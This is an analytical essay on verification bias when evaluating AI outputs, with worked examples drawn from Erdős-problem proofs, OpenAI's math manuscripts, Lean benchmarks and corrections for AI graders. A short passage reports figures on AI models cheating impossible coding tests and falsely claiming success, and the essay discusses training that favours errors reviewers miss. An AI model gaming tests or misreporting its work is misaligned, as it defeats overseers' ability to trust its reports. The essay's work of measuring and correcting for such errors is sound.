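The error rate among the checked proofs is 12.5% (40/320), but the true rate is 26%. The grader's sensitivity also looks higher than it is. The grader flagged 32 of the 40 errors that the experts confirmed (80%), but only 154 of all 260 errors (59%).

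If someone recorded which proofs were hard, the evaluator can scale up each row separately and recover the 260 errors. Without that record, the evaluator has only the 12.5%. If the experts check none of the hard proofs, the record doesn't help because positivity fails, and the evaluator can learn only that 10% of the easy proofs are wrong.

Difficulty causes no bias if hard and easy proofs are wrong equally often and the grader does equally well on both. A correct proof can be tedious to confirm, so an evaluator can't assume that unchecked outputs are worse.

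### Answers to 700 Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent called Aletheia the 700 problems that the site listed as open in December 2025. Aletheia runs on Google's Gemini model and includes an AI grader that judges proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. The researchers relied on this grader because they had too few experts to read an answer to every problem.

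| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to the agent | 700 |
| Answers that the grader passed as potentially correct | 212 |
| Passed answers that mathematicians could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Of these, fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Of these, technically correct | 63 |
| Technically correct and a solution to the intended problem | 13 |
| Apparently new solutions among the 13 | 4 |

The mathematicians looked only at the 212 answers that the grader passed. Among 200 of those answers, 137 (68.5%) were wrong. Because the mathematicians didn't look at the rejected answers, nobody knows how many of those were correct.

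This is selection on the grader's verdict, but in the opposite direction from medicine. The mathematicians were looking for correct proofs, so they verified those the grader had cleared instead of those it had flagged. Because the verified subset contains no flagged proofs, the naive sensitivity is 0% and the naive specificity is 100%, regardless of the grader's actual accuracy.

The counts do set some limits. The table below treats the 488 problems without a passed answer as rejected answers and leaves out the 12 answers the mathematicians found ambiguous.

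| Correct answers among the 488 | Specificity (correct answers that the grader passed) | Sensitivity (wrong answers that it rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 78% |
| 24 (5%) | 72% | 77% |
| 49 (10%) | 56% | 76% |
| 154 (31.5%, as among passed answers) | 29% | 71% |

The sensitivity is at most 78%, because 137 wrong answers are known to have passed. It would be lower if the agent gave no answer to some of the 488 problems. The specificity is almost unknown. Even if the grader was no worse than chance, it could have passed between 29% and 100% of the correct answers. For the same reason, the 13 solved problems are a minimum. If one in a hundred of the 488 answers also solved the intended problem, the agent solved about 18 problems.

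The 68.5% figure also has weaknesses. Most of the mathematicians on the first team were not specialists in the relevant field. They worked quickly to narrow the 212 answers to 27, which specialists then examined closely. The other 185 received only the quick check, which makes this a case of differential verification. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that speed may have made the first judgments noisier, so some correct but unfamiliar arguments could be among the 137.

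Graders sometimes disagreed even after closer reading. Five mathematicians graded the agent's first answer to problem 1051. Four accepted it, and the fifth rejected it because it justified an important step only by appealing to "standard comparison theorems". They still disagreed after discussing it, and the researchers used an answer from another run instead.

The choice of what to count as correct had a larger effect. Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers solved a misreading of the problem, often a trivial one. The error rate among passed answers is 68.5% if only the logic matters and 93.5% if the answer must also solve the problem Erdős intended. Computer checking would not have removed this difference. In *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI systems that write formal proofs, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress that a machine-checked proof establishes only the formal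 statement. Someone still has to decide whether that statement captures the intended problem and whether the result is new. In the Erdős project, the number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to four as people searched the older literature.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts of mathematical results from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families. It announced the release in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, a family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs.

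About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, that would be about 156 results with a Lean proof and 216 without.

Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release. A sign error had invalidated a central argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. The company also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to correcting an outdated citation.

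Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the problems, while Infobae's later article credits outside experts. The three withdrawals would be good evidence about the remaining papers if an audit had carefully checked every manuscript and found only three beyond repair, but much weaker evidence if the errors were found by whoever happened to read those papers.

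It is unclear why only some results received a Lean proof. OpenAI plans to add more "as they become available", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. This suggests that work on the others is unfinished or hasn't succeeded. A proof may be hard to write in Lean because it is long or because it relies on earlier theorems that Lean's library doesn't contain. An evaluator could record both factors and correct for them. But a proof may also be hard to formalize because it is wrong, and then whether a result is verified depends on whether it is correct.

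A biopsy can find cancer or find none, but a finished Lean proof can only confirm a result, and an unfinished one doesn't show whether the result is right or wrong. The formal statements of the 156 results are therefore all true, however many errors there are in the rest of the collection. An evaluator who applied the Begg–Greenes reasoning to them would find no errors among the 156 and estimate none among the other 216. The three withdrawals show that this estimate would be wrong. Weighting also fails, because a wrong result cannot receive a finished Lean proof, so no verified case can represent it.

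The formalised results may also contain a different kind of error, in which the formal statement doesn't match the original problem. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements match. Such mismatches can be common, as the Erdős answers show, although those came from an agent that hadn't been given the website's definitions.

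The error rate among the results without a Lean proof is unknown. The three withdrawn manuscripts imply an error rate of at least 0.4% for the whole collection, but the true rate could be far higher because 58% of the main results have no Lean proof. Fakti.bg, citing Retraction Watch, quotes a company representative who put the share published without full verification at about 50%. The representative may have counted other kinds of checking besides Lean.

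Mathematicians have begun to read the unformalised manuscripts, but they choose what to read based on their interests and expertise. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae.

Whether a paper gets checked also depends on how readable it is. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Someone who gives up on a paper usually records no verdict, so the papers with a public verdict are likely to be the clearer ones. If unclear papers are wrong more often, these verdicts will make the collection look more accurate than it is. Nobody has recorded how clear each paper is, which could be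 used to correct for this bias.

AI systems have also graded some of the outputs. When the same mathematician asked ChatGPT about one of the high-profile results, the reply described it as "a serious hallucination". *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that OSVerify, a checking agent built by Liu's group, found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. If the 11 were a random sample and the agent was right each time, at least about 70% of the collection would contain a mistake. But the agent's verdicts are index test results, not gold labels. A mistake can also be a wrong citation or an easily filled gap, so even a confirmed 70% would not mean that most of the results are false.

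Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some of the proofs without a Lean version contain errors, possibly serious ones. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Readers would then have had more reason to trust those first manuscripts, but they would have learned nothing about the error rate in the unverified ones.

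Before any of this, OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published only what it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The 372 families amount to about 9% of the problems. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of failures as well. If those included the model's attempted proofs, mathematicians could find out how often it presents a wrong proof as a right one, which they can't learn from the published manuscripts.

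### Problems that a computer can check

The mathematician Terence Tao has similarly complained that, in AI mathematics in general, people announce the successes and not the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) respond in *FrontierMath Erdős* with a benchmark whose problems they fixed in advance. Five AI models each attempted to prove or disprove the same 68 open conjectures in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four solved none. Every attempt counts, so the benchmark has no unverified cases.

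The selection happens earlier, when designers decide which problems to include in a benchmark. Two previous benchmarks of open problems, with 101 and 50 problems, include only those whose solution is hard to find but easy for a computer to check, such as a particular graph or polynomial. Most open problems require a proof of a general statement and have no such solution. Even the easy checks can fail. In July 2026, designers removed two problems from one of these benchmarks because the checking programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

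Lean allows many more problems, because only the statement of the conjecture has to fit its language. It still excludes conjectures that need definitions missing from its library. A model can also find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, so it may have had a valid proof for a problem recorded as unsolved in this benchmark.

The success rate for Lean proofs on these 68 conjectures is known, though mistakes in the formal statements could affect it. Google's Formal Conjectures project supplied 50 of the statements, and AI wrote the other 18, which Bloom reviewed. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, warns that errors may remain. The share of conjectures for which a model found a correct argument is unknown, but for GPT-6 Astra it is probably at least 3%.

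The result also can't be extended to the other open Erdős problems, because Bloom chose the 68 from 652 for their interest and difficulty, by what he calls "a very personal and subjective judgement". The models would probably do better on the rest, so this selection makes AI look worse. It also shows that a proof can be very hard to find even when it is easy to check.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems then in the Formal Conjectures collection. The agent resolved nine. The denominator is clear, but it includes only statements that contributors had chosen to formalise. If they preferred short, simple statements, the success rate depends on that preference, which nobody recorded.

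First Proof, another project they describe, used human referees instead. Mathematicians contributed problems from their own research that they had solved but not published. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems and received 39 proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Thirty expert referees assessed the proofs without knowing which system had written each one. Each proof had two or three referees, so the ten problems required between 78 and 117 reports, and the organisers would have to repeat the work for every new system. Seven of the ten problems had at least one proof that received a passing grade.

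| | FrontierMath Erdős | First Proof, second round |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 68 open conjectures | 10 solved but unpublished problems |
| Check | Lean | Two or three referees per proof |
| Coverage | Every attempt | All 39 submitted proofs |
| Known | Share of conjectures proved or disproved in Lean | Share of problems with a proof that referees passed |
| Unknown | Correct arguments that the models didn't formalise | Wrong verdicts by the referees |

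The results differ so much, 3% against 70%, mainly because the problems differ. First Proof's problems have short proofs, while mathematicians had failed for years to solve those in FrontierMath Erdős. First Proof is still the better model for measuring an error rate, because referees read every proof, including those that a computer could not have checked. However, its verdicts are less certain. A grade may not reflect whether the proof was correct, because referees also judged novelty, exposition and citations, and could ask for revisions to a flawed proof instead of rejecting it.

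### Tasks on which the checkers are unreliable

First Proof's organisers could rely on referees who usually recognise a bad proof, but such referees may not exist for some other work. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue this about research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. They distinguish tasks by how clear the success criteria are and how reliable human judgment is.

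| Kind of task | Clear criteria | Human judgment | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisp | Yes | Experts reliably agree | Proving a theorem |
| Fuzzy but easy to supervise | No | Reliable | Deciding whether a photograph shows a bus |
| Fuzzy and hard to supervise | No | Systematically flawed | Judging what a safety test implies about a more advanced AI |

They classify proofs as crisp, but that description fits a finished Lean proof better than a proof in ordinary language. The five mathematicians, for example, disagreed over problem 1051.

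Bowkis and colleagues start from a plan to let AI agents do more and more of the research needed to make the next generation of AI safe. Each generation would need an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new system is not pursuing a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues identify two hard-to-supervise tasks that are particularly important in producing this assessment.

The first is deciding what the available tests measure. Researchers can't safely deploy a powerful system where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it misbehaves. They have to use stand-ins, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much they can infer from the results about the system itself.

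Combining evidence that shares the same weaknesses can also make the overall assessment badly overconfident, even if each study is sound on its own terms. Suppose five studies all find a system safe, and each has a 10% chance of missing a danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. If all five depend on the same doubtful assumption, the chance could be as high as 1 in 10.

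For work of this kind, the error rate can remain unknown even if reviewers read every output, because the reference standard itself is faulty. The routine sputum test for tuberculosis had the same fault, but researchers could count the cases it missed because they had a better test. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment lacks a safe way to discover such mistakes. If an assessment is too optimistic, developers may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

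An evaluator might measure the error rate on tasks with clear right answers and apply it to tasks that are hard to supervise. This is the most severe form of checking only the easy outputs, because none of the hard-to-supervise tasks has a trustworthy gold label. Even if the evaluator records each task's difficulty, the data can't show how the error rate differs between the two kinds of task.

Researchers can measure some error rates by setting tasks whose answers they already know. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures for coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Any claim to have completed an impossible task is false, so nobody has to judge the quality of the work. But these figures can't be used as error rates for research judgments, where honest mistakes may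 be more common than false reports.

The evidence that people make systematic errors of judgment in research is mostly historical. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, the supposed medium for light waves, without good evidence. They corrected the mistake because later experiments exposed it. Psychologists, whose hypotheses are harder to test, have corrected their errors less effectively. These examples show that whole fields can be wrong for a long time, but not how often a reviewer would approve a faulty alignment study today.

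Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers also make undetected errors, but they expect AI agents' errors to be harder to find, partly because agents may make mistakes unfamiliar to reviewers, and partly because training on human approval favours errors that reviewers miss. Both reasons are plausible, but the paper gives no measured rate of undetected errors for either humans or AI agents on these tasks. Its argument is therefore a stronger reason to distrust a low measured error rate than to accept any particular estimate of the true rate.

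## Do the medical corrections work for AI outputs?

The arithmetic of the medical corrections is the same for AI outputs. Whether the corrections work depends on how cases were chosen for checking and whether the checks are accurate. An invented example shows how much the choice of cases matters when every check is accurate.

### A thousand outputs with few hard ones checked

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 600 easy to check and 400 hard. Errors occur in 5% of the easy outputs and 30% of the hard ones. Experts check 300 easy outputs and 10 hard ones, chosen at random within each group, and happen to find errors at exactly the true rates.

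| | Outputs | Wrong | Checked | Wrong among checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 30 | 300 | 15 |
| Hard | 400 | 120 | 10 | 3 |
| All | 1,000 | 150 | 310 | 18 |

The naive error rate is 18/310, or 5.8%, while the true rate is 15%. An evaluator who recorded which outputs were hard can correct this by weighting the checked outputs. Each checked easy output counts as 2 outputs and each checked hard one as 40, so the 15 errors found among easy outputs and the 3 found among hard ones give an estimate of 15 × 2 + 3 × 40 = 150 wrong outputs out of 1,000, or 15%.

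This estimate is right on average but very imprecise. One error more or fewer among the ten hard outputs would have changed it to 19% or 11%. With three errors in ten, the true rate among hard outputs could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the overall rate could be between about 6% and 29%. A simple random sample of about 35 outputs would have been just as precise, so most of the 300 easy checks added very little precision.

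If nobody recorded difficulty, the 5.8% stays uncorrected. It looks precise, because its usual 95% margin is about ±2.6 points, and nobody could tell from the 310 verdicts that the true rate is more than twice as high.

If the experts checked no hard outputs, those outputs could contain anywhere from 0 to 400 errors. Adding the roughly 30 errors in the easy outputs gives an overall error rate between 3% and 43%. This range assumes that the experts chose the 300 easy outputs at random. Without that assumption, a formula in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) widens the range to between 1.5% and 71.5%.

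Recording how difficult each question is can take some of the effort that checking would. Choi and colleagues instead use a model's stated confidence in each answer, which takes little effort to collect. They group the answers by confidence and check a random sample within each group. The stated confidence can be inaccurate as long as the groups have different error rates. They tested this on GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with an answer key, by hiding the key and simulating 5,000 audits. The model had answered 80.5% of the questions correctly. With 200 checks per audit, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.5 percentage points when each group received checks in proportion to its size, and 4.6 points when every group received the same number. By the standard formula, a random sample that ignored confidence would have had a typical error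 of about 2.8 points, so grouping by confidence helped slightly with proportional checks and increased the error by a larger amount with equal ones.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An AI grader can assess every output, including those no expert checks, but some of its assessments are wrong. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen solved the equivalent medical problem with a formula for estimating the share of people with a disease from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in November 2025) applies that formula to AI graders.

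Let θ be the share of outputs that are right and p the share that the grader passes. Let q₁ be the share of right outputs that it passes and q₀ the share of wrong outputs that it flags. The passed outputs consist of right ones that it correctly passed and wrong ones that it missed:

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Lee and colleagues, and later papers that build on their work, count "correct" as the positive verdict, so they call q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. If a positive result instead means that the grader flags an error, q₁ is the specificity and q₀ is the sensitivity. Mixing the two conventions can make the estimate badly wrong. In Lee and colleagues' main example, q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7. If 80% of outputs are right, the grader passes 78%, and the formula gives (0.78 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6, or 80%. With q₁ and q₀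 swapped, it gives 113%.

Rogan–Gladen and Begg–Greenes fail in different situations because they use different figures from the gold labels. Begg–Greenes uses predictive values, such as the share of passed outputs that are right, while Rogan–Gladen uses q₁ and q₀.

| How the evaluator chose outputs for gold labels | Begg–Greenes | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Works | Works |
| By the grader's verdict | Works | Fails |
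| By true status, such as equal numbers of right and wrong outputs | Fails | Works |
| By difficulty, which affects the error rate | Fails | Works only if the grader does equally well on easy and hard outputs |

An evaluator who recorded difficulty can rescue either method in the last row by correcting within each level.

Lee and colleagues emphasise the third row. Developers often build a set of gold labels to study a grader's mistakes, and the share of right outputs in that set may differ from the share in later use. In their simulations, Rogan–Gladen was unbiased when only this share changed, while the alternatives were biased. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports the same result from an independent test. As the share of right outputs in the gold-labelled set varied, the average bias of Rogan–Gladen stayed below 0.7 percentage points, while a rival method was off by as much as 14.

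### Whether the grader saves any checking

The denominator of the formula, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is a measure of test quality called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes right and wrong outputs at the same rate. Dividing by a small J magnifies any chance error in the numerator.

Lee and colleagues derived confidence intervals that allow for this. They tested them on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The votes served as gold labels, and GPT-4.1-mini was the grader. The correction reduced the bias for all six chatbots. The 95% intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

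An evaluator could ignore the grader and estimate the error rate from the gold labels alone. By Lee and colleagues' formula, if q₀ and q₁ are equal, using the grader gives a better estimate only when both exceed about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where half the outputs are right. If 85% of outputs are right, as in the invented example, both must exceed about 91%. None of the seven graders that Lee and colleagues tried on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark.

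Choi and colleagues had eight models grade one another's answers. Only 6 of the 56 pairings on MMLU-Pro would have reduced the number of human labels needed, and none would have on a benchmark that includes images. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, yet using it would have required four times as many human labels as checking answers at random. When most answers are right, a grader that passes nearly everything will agree with the truth most of the time, so high agreement is weak evidence of a good grader. The comparison favors graders because it leaves out the work of finding enough wrong answers to measure q₀.

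Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Rogan–Gladen with several other estimators in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, assuming that evaluators choose outputs for gold labels at random. On votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with a random tenth of the votes as gold labels, the 90% intervals for Rogan–Gladen were almost useless at 76 to 96 points wide, compared with 27 to 30 points for the best alternatives. For yes-or-no verdicts, one of these alternatives reduces to the Begg–Greenes estimate of how many outputs are right.

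With randomly chosen gold labels, Begg–Greenes is the better of the two medical methods. But even the best alternatives gained little from the graders here. Each comparison had only 41 to 49 gold labels, and the textbook formula gives an interval about 23 to 26 points wide from those labels alone.

### Weak graders and borrowed figures

Rogan–Gladen tolerates a change in the share of right outputs, but measuring a grader once and reusing the figures for other AI systems can still go badly wrong. Fiedler (2026) shows this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, which compares the accuracy of two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, using two AI graders and one set of figures for both models.

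On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The corrected comparison put Gemma 33 points behind with one grader and 22 points behind with the other, and neither 95% interval included zero. The raw verdicts also put Gemma behind, but only by about 12 points. The graders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers (J of 0.09 and 0.18) than Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53). When q₀ and q₁ were measured separately for each model, the correction no longer put Gemma significantly behind, but the intervals were about 100 points wide.

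Prediction-powered inference did better. This method adjusts the pass rate by the average gap between the grader's verdicts and the gold labels, and the version Fiedler used relies less on the grader when the grader is weak. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but estimated the lead at 13 to 15 points.

Fiedler recommends that evaluators report J for each model and the difference between models. A large difference is a warning that the comparison may be misleading, but it can also be misleading when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the two models were nearly tied and their J values did not differ significantly, yet the shared figures showed Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero.

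### When the grader's accuracy comes from easy outputs

Fiedler also warns that these diagnostics would not detect a mismatch between the answers with gold labels and the answers the model gives later. Checking only easy outputs creates such a mismatch.

Suppose a grader judges all 1,000 outputs in the invented example. It passes 90% of right outputs, whether easy or hard. It flags 90% of wrong easy outputs but only half of wrong hard ones.

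| | Right | Right and passed | Wrong | Wrong and flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 570 | 513 | 30 | 27 |
| Hard | 280 | 252 | 120 | 60 |
| All | 850 | 765 | 150 | 87 |

The grader passes 765 right outputs and 63 wrong ones, so p is 0.828. Its true q₀ over all outputs is 87/150, or 58%, and with that value the formula correctly estimates that 85% of outputs are right. An evaluator with gold labels only for easy outputs would estimate q₀ at 90%. The formula would then give (0.828 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8, or 91% right, which puts the error rate at 9% instead of 15%.

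The uncorrected share of flagged outputs, 17.2%, is closer to the truth. This is partly luck, because the 85 false alarms roughly offset the 63 missed errors. But it shows that a correction can make an estimate worse even if the evaluator measured the grader perfectly on the outputs that had gold labels.

If the evaluator's figures are q₁′ and q₀′ and the true ones are q₁ and q₀, the error in the estimated share of right outputs is

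[(1 − θ)(q₀′ − q₀) − θ(q₁′ − q₁)] / (q₀′ + q₁′ − 1).

In the example, this is 0.15 × 0.32/0.8, or 6 percentage points. The second term is zero because the grader passes correct outputs equally often whether they are easy or hard. If it passed only 70% of the correct hard outputs, the two mistakes would nearly cancel, and the estimated error rate would be 16%. An evaluator who has measured the grader only on easy outputs therefore can't even assume that the corrected error rate is too low.

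*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem in content moderation. Risky posts with a wide audience may be harder for an AI labeller to judge. If so, any Rogan–Gladen correction that uses error rates from a conveniently chosen validation set will be biased.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that q₀ and q₁ may depend on features such as the length or style of a response, and suggest measuring them separately in each group. For the hard outputs, this would give (0.78 + 0.5 − 1)/0.4, or the correct 70%. But the experts in the example found only three wrong hard outputs, far too few to measure q₀. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an AI grader judged whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one dataset, the researchers had only three gold labels for items outside the catalogue, and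 three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

### Training labels corrected with the same figures

Developers can also use a grader's verdicts to train a model, rewarding it for outputs that pass. Because the verdicts are sometimes wrong, a developer might replace each one with the probability that the output is right. Chen and colleagues give the formulas, which follow from Bayes' theorem:

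P(right | passed) = θq₁/p

P(right | flagged) = θ(1 − q₁)/(1 − p).

With the easy-only figures, θ is 0.91, so every passed output gets a label of 0.99 and every flagged output gets 0.53.

| Verdict | Corrected label | Easy outputs that are right | Hard outputs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 0.99 | 99% | 81% |
| Flagged | 0.53 | 68% | 32% |

Of the 828 outputs that passed, 63 are wrong, including 60 hard ones, but the labels imply that only about 9 are. Training on these labels would reward those 60 wrong answers as much as the right ones that passed.

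Using the correct overall figures, with a q₀ of 58%, would change the labels only to 0.92 and 0.49, and each would still be the same for easy and hard outputs. An estimate of the overall error rate can be right if mistakes cancel, but training depends on individual labels, where they don't. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* makes the same distinction between a grader's effect on a reported rate and its reliability on each item.

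The incentive to be right is also weaker on hard outputs. Right answers get an average corrected label of 0.94, wrong easy answers 0.58 and wrong hard answers 0.76. The advantage of being right is 0.37 on easy outputs but only 0.18 on hard ones. Any labels based on the verdict alone would give twice the advantage on easy outputs, because the grader's J is 0.8 on easy outputs and 0.4 on hard ones. How much this would harm a real model would have to be tested, since a model may apply what it learns on easy outputs to hard ones.

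Training can also make the correction out of date. Suppose training eliminates 58 of the 87 errors that the grader flagged and none of the 63 that it missed. The true error rate falls from 15% to 9.2%, but the grader now flags only 29 of the 92 remaining errors, or 32%. An evaluator who still used the old q₀ of 58%, which was right before training, would estimate an error rate of 4.1%.

### Errors that training hides

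Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval favours errors that reviewers miss, so training can hide errors from people as well as from AI graders. Medicine has no close parallel, because although biopsies miss some cancers, finding the others doesn't make the next patient's cancer harder to find.

Random checking answers part of this objection. If the training used only an AI grader's verdicts, experts can check a random sample of the new outputs, find errors that the grader misses and measure its q₀ again. The new value would replace the old figure of 58%. Experts would have to repeat the check after each round of training, because every round can change which errors remain.

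Random checking doesn't help if the experts miss the same errors as the grader. Suppose the experts recognise all 30 wrong easy outputs but only 60 of the 120 wrong hard ones. Even if they checked all 1,000 outputs, they would report an error rate of 9% instead of 15%. If the grader flagged the same 60 hard errors and 27 of the easy ones, it would seem to catch 87 of 90 errors, or 97%, when it really caught 87 of 150, or 58%. Agreement between the grader and the experts would then look like evidence that both are reliable.

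A second AI grader may be a poor replacement for the experts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 82 papers from Nature-family journals. Criticisms overlapped in 21% of comparisons between AI reviewers and 3% of comparisons between human reviewers. This measures shared criticisms rather than shared mistakes, but AI reviewers that make the same criticisms may well miss the same problems. Bowkis and colleagues expect such correlations because AI agents often share weights, data and training methods.

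Some outputs have no reference standard, such as a judgment about what a safety test implies for a more advanced system. A random sample of these outputs would be representative, but nobody could tell which ones are wrong. Similarly, trying to prove a random sample of results in Lean would show what share Lean can confirm, but not how many of the others are wrong.

### What evaluators can do that doctors cannot

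If the reference standard is sound, AI outputs are in some ways easier to study than patients. Checking an output requires no clinical reason, and checking a correct one does no harm. An evaluator can therefore select outputs at random, including ones that the grader passed and ones that look extremely difficult. Random selection keeps a preference for easy outputs from biasing the sample, even if nobody recorded difficulty.

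Software can also log how it chose each output to check, the chance of selection, and the grader's verdict, whereas doctors often leave no record of why they ordered a biopsy. If a program made the choice from logged facts, the evaluator knows the verification probabilities and can weight by them, as long as none is zero. The log is less useful if it leaves out what happens after an expert receives the output, because the expert may give up on a proof that is hard to follow. In the invented example, each checked hard output stands for 40, so if the experts had given up on two of the ten, the possible range of the error rate would have been 8 percentage points wide before allowing for chance.

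An evaluator can also ask the system for more outputs, whereas researchers can't produce more patients with a rare condition. This helps when measuring a grader on hard outputs, because estimating q₀ to within about ten points takes around 100 wrong outputs. At an error rate of 30%, that means checking about 330 hard outputs. They should come from new questions, because repeated answers to one question may contain the same mistake. A fresh sample measures the system's general error rate but doesn't show whether an output already in use is right.

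Expert time remains the main limit. In Kim and colleagues' study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. At that pace, 330 checks would take about 52 hours. Checking a whole proof or paper would take far longer than rating one criticism of it.

When experts can check only a few outputs, a random sample does not always give the most accurate estimate. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) estimated how closely a grader's scores track human scores. They drew 20 random subsets and sent experts the one in which the grader agreed with other AI models about as much as it did over the whole collection. This reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with random selection, but the estimate may be biased. The method uses agreement between AI models as a guide to agreement with people, so it may do badly on outputs where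 the models make the same mistakes.

When outputs have no trusted check, evaluators need another way to find out what reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds of stand-in task. One is work that specialists can judge but non-specialists can't, so that specialists can count the errors that non-specialist reviewers overlook. The other is research completed after the AI system's training data ends, so that the result is known but the system hasn't seen it. With either kind, evaluators could measure how often reviewers miss errors. If they applied those rates to research that no specialist can judge, they would still be assuming that reviewers miss errors equally often there, and choosing the stand-in tasks at random can't test that assumption.
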